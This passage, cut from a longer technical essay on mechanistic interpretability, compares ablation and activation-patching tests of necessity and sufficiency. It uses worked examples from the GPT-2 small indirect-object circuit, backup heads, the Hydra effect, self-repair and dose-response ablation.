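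To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage on average. For the median component on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as substituting the activation from a randomly chosen prompt. They argue that the extra damage from the other methods comes from spoofing, because the constant also carries no information about the prompt. Tests of necessity that use those methods therefore tend to overstate how much a component matters.

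Corrupted runs have a similar problem. An older method corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping one name for the other, again in GPT-2 small. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, so the noise had disrupted the copying step as well as removing information. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise.

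So the same heads are sufficient with one corruption and half sufficient with the other. Noise makes a circuit look more AND-like than it is, because restoring a component cannot recover the answer while later components are malfunctioning.

### Components that push against the answer

Some heads lower the score of the right answer, and they can produce false results even when every contribution is additive. In the earlier example of three equal units, the output is the first minus the second plus the third. The first and third units each pass both tests, so either one looks like the single bottleneck, but only because the second unit subtracts from the output.

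Measuring effects by probability can miss harmful components. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs with swapped names, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Patching L11H10, a head that works against the right name, lowered it by 0.022, too little to pass their detection threshold. The logit difference has no lower bound and did detect the head.

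Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can make a patch that simply breaks the model look successful. When the clean and corrupted scores are equal and opposite, a patch that leaves the model with no preference counts as 50% recovery in denoising and 50% damage in noising. A purely destructive patch would then make the component look additive, as if it supplied half of the behaviour. Looking at the logits of the two names separately would expose the error.

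Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effect of a whole group of heads can reverse. Removing the 118 heads outside the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit's 26 heads were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had been removed. As a result, removing every head in the model lowered the logit difference less (3.68) than removing the circuit alone (4.75). This held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. They also found that the sign of an interaction is hard to interpret for harmful heads. Two heads that write the wrong name had denoising effects of −0.8 and −1.6 and positive interactions. A positive interaction normally indicates an AND-like part, but here it means that the heads do less harm in the clean run than in the corrupted one.

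Interference can also look like redundancy. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) selected a set of heads in a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters and set all the others to zero. The selected heads alone kept 69.9% of the full model's accuracy, while removing them from the full model reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. This pattern matches an OR gate, in which the selected heads are enough but others can replace them. The paper notes that zeroing the other heads may instead have helped by removing some that interfered.

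### The choice of corrupted prompt

The corrupted prompt determines which of a gate's inputs the experiment changes. In the toy "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, the head that carries "Nobel" is necessary but not sufficient when random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace". If the researcher replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head is enough to bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is correct in both runs. The head then passes both tests, so the experiment doesn't detect the AND gate, even though the circuit still needs both words.

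The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, the noising and denoising rankings of the heads had a correlation of 0.509. When they swapped the two names instead, the correlation rose to 0.919. A sentence with swapped names still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition respond much the same way as before the corruption. L5H5 ranked second under noising with unrelated names, but fell out of the top 26 with swapped names.

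Across tasks, the tests agreed best when the two prompts were most alike. The correlation was 0.996 for a task in which the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. It was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for a task of completing a range of years, where the prompts differed more. This fits the product rule, since smaller changes in a component and its surroundings allow less interaction. Close agreement between the tests may therefore mean only that the prompts were too similar to reveal a gate.

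Noising and denoising can also agree because the model is artificial. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on transformers they have compiled from short programs, so that they know the circuits in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component. A method can do well on those 99 models without handling cases where noising and denoising disagree.

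### Averaging over prompts

Most published effects are averages over many prompts, and an average can hide a gate or the fact that different components handle different prompts. Suppose head A alone handles half of the prompts and head B alone handles the other half. The average score is 1 with both heads, 0.5 with either one and 0 with neither. Noising A lowers the average by 0.5 and denoising A raises it by 0.5, so the heads look additive. On any single prompt, however, one head is a bottleneck that passes both tests and the other does nothing.

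Two heads that form an AND gate on half of the prompts and an OR gate on the rest give the same four averages. The heads in the margin example would do this when scored by accuracy if b were 3 on half of the prompts and 1 on the others. Results for individual prompts distinguish these cases. With a division of labor, A is both necessary and sufficient on some prompts and neither on the others. With a mixture of gates, A is necessary but not sufficient on the AND prompts, and sufficient but not necessary on the OR prompts. If the heads are additive in a graded score, each contributes its share on every prompt.

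Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, searched Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for a separate circuit on each of five sentence pairs with different names. Each circuit had six components. Only one head appeared in all five circuits and one more in four, while most of the other 16 components appeared in just one. An average over the five pairs would hide these differences. But the differences do not prove that the model uses a different mechanism for each pair of names, because if a behaviour has several minimal sufficient sets, a search that adds one component at a time may find a different set on each run.

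### Other causal tests that come apart

Khemais also compared two tests of each complete circuit. One restored the six components in a corrupted run, and the other set them to zero in a clean run. On a scale where 1 is the full effect, the results differed by 0.224 to 0.852. Interactions may explain some of this gap, but the tests also used different replacement values, so the gap alone does not show which gate is present. Because each kind of test can miss an effect that the other detects, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses both ablation and patching in both directions, and uses "necessity" and "sufficiency" only as names for the results of those operations.

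Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, went further and separated four kinds of evidence about attention heads. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, on one-step problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. The tests were:

- Necessity: set the head's output to zero and measure how far the log probability of the right answer falls.
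- Decodability: check whether a simple classifier can read the type of problem from the head's output.
- Repair: after zeroing the head, restore its own clean output at some positions in the same prompt.
- Transfer: copy the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a matched prompt that asks for the opposite one.

On Qwen's clock problems, zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. Restoring the leading head's output over the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's output from a problem about adding hours into one about subtracting them. The log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the copied output came from another subtraction problem, so the head was not carrying "addition". Quirke ran this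 transfer test on eight heads or groups of heads that had passed the other three tests, and all eight failed.

The two tests' results do not show noising and denoising disagreeing, because the repair test restores the same component that the researcher has just removed. Restoring it at every position would undo the ablation. A high repair score therefore shows where in the text the head matters, not that its output could produce the behaviour in a corrupted run. The transfer test is closer to denoising but stricter, because the copied output has to beat matched controls and change which answer the model ranks first. An AND-like arrangement could explain the transfer failures if other components continued to specify the target prompt's operation. The failures could also occur because the head carries general context and no particular operation.

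The negative results also have limits. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. To check that the test could detect transfer, Quirke inserted an activation pattern already known to specify a task. This raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt named the opposite task, as it did in the tests of the heads. In a small transformer trained for the purpose, transfer against an opposing prompt worked in one of three training runs.

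## Backup attention heads as an OR-like arrangement

Researchers usually treat the name movers of GPT-2 small and their backups as an OR-like arrangement, in which the backups copy the name if the name movers cannot. Later experiments partly support this explanation, but they also show that the arrangement differs from an OR gate, because about two thirds of the backup heads' final contribution appears only after the name movers stop working.

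### How the circuit picks a name

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI task to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that the name has appeared before. Induction heads usually continue repeated sequences: if B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B after the next A. They rely on previous token heads, which record at each position which token came just before it.
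2. Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for subject) carry this information to the last word of the prompt. There it changes what the name movers look for, so that they attend less to "John".
3. The name movers, L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, attend from the last word to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The other two classes are the negative name movers (L10H7 and L11H10), which lower the score of the name they attend to, and eight backup name movers.

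The evidence for copying comes from the heads' weights. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To test the steering, they replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences. When the replacements carried both the wrong position and the wrong name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Reversing only the position lowered the difference to −0.99, and reversing only the name lowered it to 1.77. The name movers therefore depend more on where the repeated name appears than on which name it is.

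Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduced the steering for two of the three name movers. When they corrupted the S-inhibition signal to one name mover at a time, the logit difference fell by 28.9% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs for L9H9 and by 22.8% for L10H0, but rose by 4.9% for L9H6.

### Removing the name movers

In 2022, Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers to check whether they had missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, so they repeated their search for heads that write directly to the logits. They found that several heads with slight effects before the knockout had become the main contributors. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary.

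These eight heads behaved quite differently from one another before the knockout:

| Heads | Behavior in the intact model |
|---|---|
| L9H0, L10H1, L10H6, L10H10 | attend to the right name and copy it, much like name movers |
| L10H2, L11H9 | attend equally to both names and copy both |
| L11H2 | attends more to the first mention of the wrong name and copies it |
| L9H7 | attends to the second mention of the wrong name |

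Only four of the eight backup heads looked like spare name movers. In its main text, the paper describes L9H7 as copying the subject of a clause, but in the appendix it describes the head as writing negatively.

Two of the eight heads, L9H0 and L9H7, cannot have responded to the knockout. Heads in the same layer all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so L9H0 and L9H7 receive the same input whether or not L9H9 and L9H6 are knocked out. L10H0 is in a later layer, so knocking it out cannot affect them either. Their outputs stay the same, and any change in their measured effect must arise later in the network.

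Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit alone, with every head outside it held at its average. They removed the three name movers and then six of the backups, one after another. The logit difference fell from 2.62 to 2.11 without the name movers, and to 0.81 once the backups were also gone. The largest single drop among the backups, 0.42, came from L11H2, which favors the wrong name in the intact model, so a head's behavior before the knockout is a poor guide to its value afterwards.

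The three studies of this knockout did not all remove the heads in the same way. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because they had found zero ablation noisy. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who saw the score rise by 1%, also used mean ablation, while *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which reports a drop of 11%, sets outputs to zero by default. The replacement value probably accounts for some of the spread in results, but the studies also used different sentences.

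### Removing the backups as well

If the backups explain the small effect, removing both groups should do much more damage than removing either one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports the damage from each removal, from which the four states follow:

| Name movers | Eight backups | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 2.57 |
| removed | present | 2.29 |
| present | removed | 2.27 |
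| removed | removed | 1.27 |

Each group contributes about 0.3 when the other is present and about 1.0 when it is absent. The interaction is 2.57 − 2.29 − 2.27 + 1.27 = −0.72, so the two groups are OR-like. Removing both groups causes a loss of 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven heads' separate effects, whereas the effects of heads in a random set of the same size were approximately additive.

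However, half of the logit difference remains when both groups are removed. An OR gate with these two inputs would output nothing in the last row, so either the list of backups is incomplete or other parts of the model also support the answer.

The three name movers appear additive rather than redundant when tested only with each other. Their separate effects add up to 0.30, and their joint effect is 0.28. A researcher who tested every combination of these three heads but left the backups intact would miss the OR-like pattern.

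### Finding backups by how much their effect grows

The paper's method for finding backups, also called conditional co-ablation, starts from a known set of primary heads, here the three name movers. It then scores each of the other 141 heads in three steps:

1. Remove the head from the intact model and measure how much the scores of all possible next tokens change.
2. Remove the primary heads, then remove the head as well, and measure the further change.
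3. Subtract the first change from the second. A large positive result means that the head matters more once the primary heads are gone.

The researchers judged the ranking against the eight backups from 2022, using the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.941. The best standard importance score calculated on the intact model, a gradient-based estimate, scored 0.665, and removing heads one at a time scored 0.603. Using only the second step scored 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from the subtraction, which moves heads that were important all along down the list.

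Despite an AUC of 0.941, many of the method's top-ranked candidates are not backups. Only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups, of which four ranked in the top eight and six in the top twenty.

The ranking depends on removing the right heads. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal disturbed the model in the most similar way. For these sets, the AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. With the right heads, the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 whether the researchers replaced heads with zeros, averages, activations from other prompts or random values, so the choice of ablation affects the ranking less than it affects the size of the knockout effect.

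The test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the eight backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads whose direct effect was large afterwards. A second list, made from the intact model alone to address this, contained five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the output. Three of the five were among the original eight. Conditional co-ablation found these five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing heads one at a time.

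Evidence from other models is weaker because none of them has a documented set of backup heads. In eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, the researchers removed the main induction heads together with ten heads chosen by the method. On average, this did 6.70 times as much damage as removing the induction heads with ten random heads. But when a gradient method that uses only the intact model chose the ten heads, the average was 6.86 times. So for models other than GPT-2 small, the results do not show that removing the primary heads first is a better way to find the backups.

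### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

A backup that has no effect until the primary heads fail can be impossible to distinguish from a head that never has any effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are working and 0 when they are not. Let b be the output of the backup, which is 1 normally and 0 after ablation. The model's score is:

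score = q + (1 − q) × b

There is also an irrelevant head, whose output is 1 as well but does not appear in the formula. In the intact model, q = 1 and the second term vanishes. The two heads then match on every standard measurement:

- Both have an output of 1.
- Removing either one leaves the score at 1.
- A tiny change in either output leaves the score unchanged, so gradient methods assign zero to both.

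Any estimate of importance based only on these measurements must be the same for the backup head and the irrelevant head. When the primary heads are removed, q = 0 and the model's score equals b. Removing the backup head then lowers the score from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant head still doesn't change it.

The formula can also be written as q + b − qb, which is an OR gate expressed in arithmetic. The proof therefore extends the earlier result about necessity to more refined measurements of a single input, which fail in the same cases as removing that input does.

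The proof does not rule out finding backups in the intact model by other means, and two simple measures do very well. The first is how strongly each head's output rises and falls with the name movers' outputs across prompts, which gave an AUC of 0.93. The second is each head's attention from the last word to the right name. This averaged 0.19 for the documented backups and 0.03 for other heads, giving an AUC of 0.96. The figure of 0.665 is therefore the best result only among scores that estimate a head's importance.

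Both measures require knowing which heads are the primary ones or what they do. They also find heads that resemble name movers, not necessarily heads that replace them. Removing the name movers together with the eight heads that fired most similarly to them was further from the effect of removing the documented backups than removing the name movers together with the eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation.

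### Active and dormant redundancy

Two arrangements can produce the same OR-like results. In active redundancy, both heads write the answer in the intact model, and either one is enough. Removing one doesn't change the other's output. In dormant redundancy, the primary head writes the answer, and the backup writes little or nothing unless the primary head is missing.

Removing the heads separately and together cannot tell these cases apart, because in each case the behavior survives the loss of either group and fails when both are removed. The four states for GPT-2 small are almost symmetrical. Removing the name movers reduces performance by 0.28 and removing the backups reduces it by 0.30, so we can't tell from these numbers which group produced the behavior in the intact model.

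Two other experiments can separate the cases. The first measures how much each head writes toward the right answer in the intact model. The second removes the primary head while holding the other head at its output from the intact run. If the behavior survives, the other head was already supplying enough, and if it fails, the behavior depended on that head changing its output in response to the removal.

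*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes both experiments for GPT-2 small. The first gives these direct contributions to the logit difference:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backups | +0.567 | +1.680 | +1.113 |
| 133 other heads | −0.773 | +0.392 | +1.165 |

If no other component had changed, removing the name movers would have eliminated almost the entire logit difference of 2.574. It fell by only 0.284, so nearly all of the remaining difference comes from changes elsewhere in the network. The arrangement is therefore mainly dormant, although the backups already contribute 0.567 in the intact model.

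The table also shows that the eight backups supply slightly less than half of the compensation. The rest comes from the other heads, including some that stop suppressing the right name. Wang and colleagues had seen this in the negative name movers, whose effect weakened after the knockout and in one case turned positive. This part of the compensation does not fit the description of a second input to an OR gate, because a head that suppresses the answer less is not another route to it.

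In the second experiment, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. The backups' response therefore matters, but without it the model still keeps about two thirds of its original preference. The drop is smaller than the backups' gain of 1.113 in direct contribution, probably because the rest of the network was still free to adjust.

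### The Hydra effect in a larger model

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar response in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. This suggests that backups are not peculiar to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

The researchers used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one whole attention or MLP layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, using 15 alternatives to reduce noise. They then converted every layer's output into logits to see how much it directly raised or lowered the model's original top answer. Comparing these values before and after the ablation showed which later layers had changed. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example,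 attention layer 20 contributed more.

In the middle layers, the later changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Backup attention heads account for only part of this. Some later attention layers added more to the answer, which is the Hydra effect itself, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it by less. The MLPs' share grew with depth. By layer 23 of 32, where the later changes followed the size of the loss most closely, almost all of the response came from MLPs.

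McGrath and colleagues also worked with whole layers, so their experiment does not identify particular backup heads. They did not remove the compensating layer together with the original one, which would have tested for an OR-like interaction. They did observe the response that dormant redundancy requires.

The Chinchilla model showed this kind of compensation even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so favors models that can work without them. Dropout is therefore not required for compensation. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups arise from dropout, and it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

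### Active redundancy among induction heads

The clearest case of active redundancy comes from a small transformer trained from scratch. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines several induction heads in the model's second layer that perform the same task. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most 1%. With only the strongest head in the layer left on, accuracy was still 98%, and some of the other heads also did well alone.

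These heads are in the same layer, so none of them can change its output in response to another's removal. The remaining heads must already have been supplying enough in the intact model, which makes the redundancy active.

The paper calls the heads additive. This is compatible with calling them OR-like because the experiment measured accuracy, and heads that are additive in logits can form an OR gate in accuracy. We would need scores in logits to tell whether the heads interact in any stronger sense.

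### Direct tests of individual sufficiency

Many claims of redundancy rest only on ablations that failed to remove the behavior. If a model still works without a head, the rest of the model must be sufficient, but this doesn't show that any single remaining head is. Calling the heads an OR gate is a stronger claim, because it implies that each head can restore the behavior alone.

The induction heads come close to meeting this prediction. Their test was a form of isolation, and it measured sufficiency directly.

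Researchers have restored the name mover heads one at a time in corrupted runs, with uneven results. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if restoring it had an effect more than two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted prompts by swapping names, only one of the three name movers passed, whether they measured probability or logit difference. *From Correlation to Cause* gives values of 1.02 for L9H9, 0.32 for L9H6 and 0.11 for L10H0. It describes the first as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which would mean that L9H9 alone restores the full preference. But the paper does not explain how it scaled these numbers, and if they are plain logits, L9H9 restores less than a third of the gap.

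Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a denoising effect of 2.575 for L9H9, about 70% of the 3.68 that the model lost when they removed every head. On this evidence, L9H9 is close to individually sufficient and the other two name movers are not, so the three are not equal inputs to an OR gate.

The backups do even less when restored alone. The three name movers ranked highest in *From Correlation to Cause*, so no backup can have scored above L10H0's 0.11. By the denoising test, none of the eight backups is sufficient on its own.

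This result is expected if the backups are dormant. In the clean run that supplies the restored output, the name movers were working, so the backups wrote little. L10H6, for example, contributes 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers are removed, and the test restores its output from the intact model. A dormant backup tested alone can therefore fail both tests, even though it helps preserve the answer after the name movers fail. It is an exception to the rule that inputs to an OR gate pass the sufficiency test, because that rule assumes that no component feeds into another, and the backup responds to the name movers.

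A fairer test would be to save a backup's output from a run on a clean prompt with the name movers disabled, then insert it into a corrupted run. Neither Wang and colleagues nor *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports this experiment, so it is unknown whether any single backup, when fully active, could restore the answer.

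## Whether self-repair really works like an OR gate

After an ablation, later components change their output so that part of the lost effect returns, which researchers call self-repair. This is only loosely like an OR gate. In an ideal OR gate, a head's backup would add nothing until the head fell below a threshold, and would then make up the whole loss. Self-repair in real networks is usually incomplete, and some of it comes from components that opposed the answer before the ablation.

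### How much of the loss returns

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. If nothing later responded to an ablation, the logit would fall by this amount. Any difference is self-repair:

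self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, whereas an OR gate would give 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. In Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, they measured the results over a million tokens of its training data. Many heads in later layers showed repair, as did heads in other families of models, but on average the logit still fell. The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token. Sometimes later components restored almost nothing, and sometimes they restored more than the head had contributed, so the model did better without it. An OR gate's output never rises when it loses an input. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that were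 not clearly related to the damage from removing it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Where the repair comes from

Dropout was an early explanation for self-repair, but it cannot be the general one, because the Hydra effect appeared in a model trained without dropout. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) report in *Copy Suppression* that copy suppression, one of the mechanisms behind repair, also occurs in such models.

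L10H7 is one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of L10H7's effect on the model's predictions across ordinary text.

In the indirect object task, the name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 and the other negative name mover, L11H10, attend to "Mary" and lower its score. When the name movers are removed, these two heads suppress "Mary" less, and its score partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues found that the two heads supplied 39% of the total change in direct contribution across all later components. The backup heads, by contrast, have no large negative effect in the intact model. They attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so removing the name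 movers makes them attend to it more and copy it.

Another part of the repair involves no head or neuron at all. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges whatever remains. If the divisor is S before the ablation and S′ after it, and no later component changes its output, then:

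change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so the self-repair from this 2% rescaling is 0.29, more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's activations with activations from other text, and for all of them when they used zeros. They put LayerNorm's share at around 30%, but they describe this figure both as a share of the self-repair and as a share of the head's direct effect, which are equal only if repair is complete. They also limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they call the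 result a rough guide. LayerNorm's contribution should be smaller when the score is a logit difference, because the rescaling then enlarges only the gap between two names. For example, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.07 to a gap of 3.5.

Neurons in MLP layers can act much like copy suppression heads. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one that depends on it subtracts 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's lost direct effect on over 40% of the tokens where that head mattered most. The helpful neurons differ from token to token. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

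None of these three mechanisms provides a second route to the answer. The backup heads are better candidates for one, and Rushing and Nanda have some evidence that they are spare name movers. When they gave the backups the version of the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began copying names. One explanation is that an earlier layer writes a signal that a name is needed, and the first head to supply one also clears the signal. Later heads would then supply a name only if the first one failed, which would be close to an OR gate. But the experiment also removes the effect of every layer between the name movers and the backups, so it does not show that the name movers alone suppress the backups.

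### Ablation as a dose

A single ablation cannot show whether a component switches on or changes in proportion to its input, so Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of the intervention in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the incorrect one.

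In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons. Giving the core its value from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's total score. They then set the core to a range of other values, and described each value by its dose:

dose = (value − midpoint of the pair) / half the difference between the pair

Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4 and half the difference is 2. When the model reads the true statement, the neuron's normal value has a dose of +1, the partner's value has a dose of −1, and the midpoint, which favors neither verdict, has a dose of 0. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of (0 − 4) / 2 = −2, which reverses the signal and pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement. If the two values were 2 and −2, zero ablation would give a dose of 0 and only remove the signal. Mean ablation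 gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose reached 5.1 in size when the values in a pair were close together.

The researchers next measured how much each later component contributed to the score at each dose. They replaced the component's output with its output on the partner statement, under the matching intervention, and recorded how far the score fell. This contribution, E, is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. It approximately followed a straight line:

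E = own + gain × dose

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the gain is how much that contribution changes per unit of dose. A component with a negative gain is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and one with a positive gain is a relay.

One neuron in Mistral's layer 31 has an own contribution of −0.393 and a gain of −0.398. The line gives −0.79 at a dose of +1, −0.39 at 0 and almost zero at −1. So the neuron works against the right verdict in the intact model, and about half as strongly when the core is neutral. A researcher who compared only those two states would see the score rise by 0.40 and could easily mistake this for a backup switching on.

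Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines for 81 later components, most of them neurons, at doses of +1, 0 and −1. The gain was reliably different from zero for 68 of them. Of the other 13, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. Among the 68, 52 were counterweights, but that proportion is specific to this sample, which consisted of components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. At doses of +½ and −½, which were not used in the fits, the lines explained from 65% of the variance in Mistral to 91% in Llama.

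LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the components they checked. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 30%, because replacing a neuron's value with one from another statement doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting the value does.

The repair was also partial, and no single component came close to restoring the whole verdict. In Gemma, the strongest counterweight restored 17% of what the full swap had removed on true statements and 25% on false ones.

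### The same test on the name movers

For GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues used the name movers L9H9 and L9H6 as the core and swapped the two names in each sentence. Ten other heads on their list for the task are in later layers, where the swap can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, the copy suppression head, had a gain of −0.886, about seven times the size of the next largest. The other six were four of the eight original backups, the third name mover (L10H0), and L11H6, which Ahmad and colleagues also class as a backup.

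L11H10's contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed, so it did not fit a line. This head responds to the name movers largely through L10H7. When the researchers controlled L10H7 together with the two name movers, L11H10 also followed a line, and the share of variance explained rose from 41% to 97%. The two remaining heads, L10H1 and L10H6, showed no reliable response. Under the measurement convention of the true-or-false task, however, all ten heads had reliable gains.

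Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar opposition without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution to the residual stream tends to point partly against the previous layer's, especially in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite. When they strengthened or weakened a layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion. The pattern was missing from GPT-2 and Phi, whose designs include dropout, so dropout is unlikely to cause it, and the pattern cannot explain the backups in GPT-2 small.

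### Does ablation recruit anything?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that deletion "releases a gain rather than recruiting one". In their view, later components already oppose the core's signal in the intact model, and ablation only lets that opposition fade. Two findings support the view that the core and these components are connected before ablation. The same components responded in the models before instruction tuning. The match between the core's output weights and a component's input weights also predicted the strength of the gain (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but not its sign.

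The claim that nothing is recruited is harder to support, because a component with a negative gain can still support the answer. For one direction in a Mistral attention head, the own contribution is +0.302 and the gain is −0.083. By the fitted line, it adds 0.22 to the right verdict in the intact model and 0.30 when the core is neutral. It counts as a counterweight, but we could just as well call it a backup that is already partly active. L10H0 is a counterweight to the other two name movers in the same sense, even though it also copies the right name.

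The fits also don't show that a straight line is the best description. A component counted among the 68 if its gain was reliably different from zero, whatever the shape of its response. A quadratic curve predicted responses at the held-out doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error, although the curvature was small. The held-out predictions were also for averages over hundreds of statements. If a component switched on sharply at a different dose for each statement, the average would still rise gradually.

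In Mistral, disturbing both core neurons at a low dose changed the later components by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each one alone. If the responses were independent and linear, the combined change would equal that sum. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the undisturbed neuron still carrying the signal when only one is disturbed, which is a form of redundancy within the core.

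The law also holds only between the core's values on the two prompts, and the response levels off beyond them. Mean ablation puts L9H6 outside this range on 40% of prompt pairs, so the law does not fully cover even the original name mover knockout. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task besides indirect object identification, at a single word position. They accept that their results do not rule out "genuine gating", in which a component has almost no connection to the core at rest and becomes active only after an ablation.

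L10H6 might be an example. It had no reliable gain in their main test, but it is one of the eight backups that Wang and colleagues found by removing all three name movers. The two experiments disturbed different heads and measured different quantities, so this is only a possibility.

### A toy counterweight

A short derivation shows how a linear counterweight would affect the tests of necessity and sufficiency. Let h be 1 when a head is clean and 0 when it is corrupted. The head adds h to the score, and a later counterweight subtracts g × h:

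score = h − g × h = (1 − g) × h

Noising the head lowers the score from 1 − g to 0, and denoising it raises the score from 0 to 1 − g, so the two tests agree. In a true OR gate they disagree, because noising one input has no effect while denoising it raises the output by 1. The toy model still shows self-repair, because the head's direct effect is 1 and removing it lowers the score by only 1 − g.

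With g = 0.3, the four states are:

| Head | Counterweight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.7 |
| removed | present | 0 |
| present | removed | 1 |
| removed | removed | 0 |

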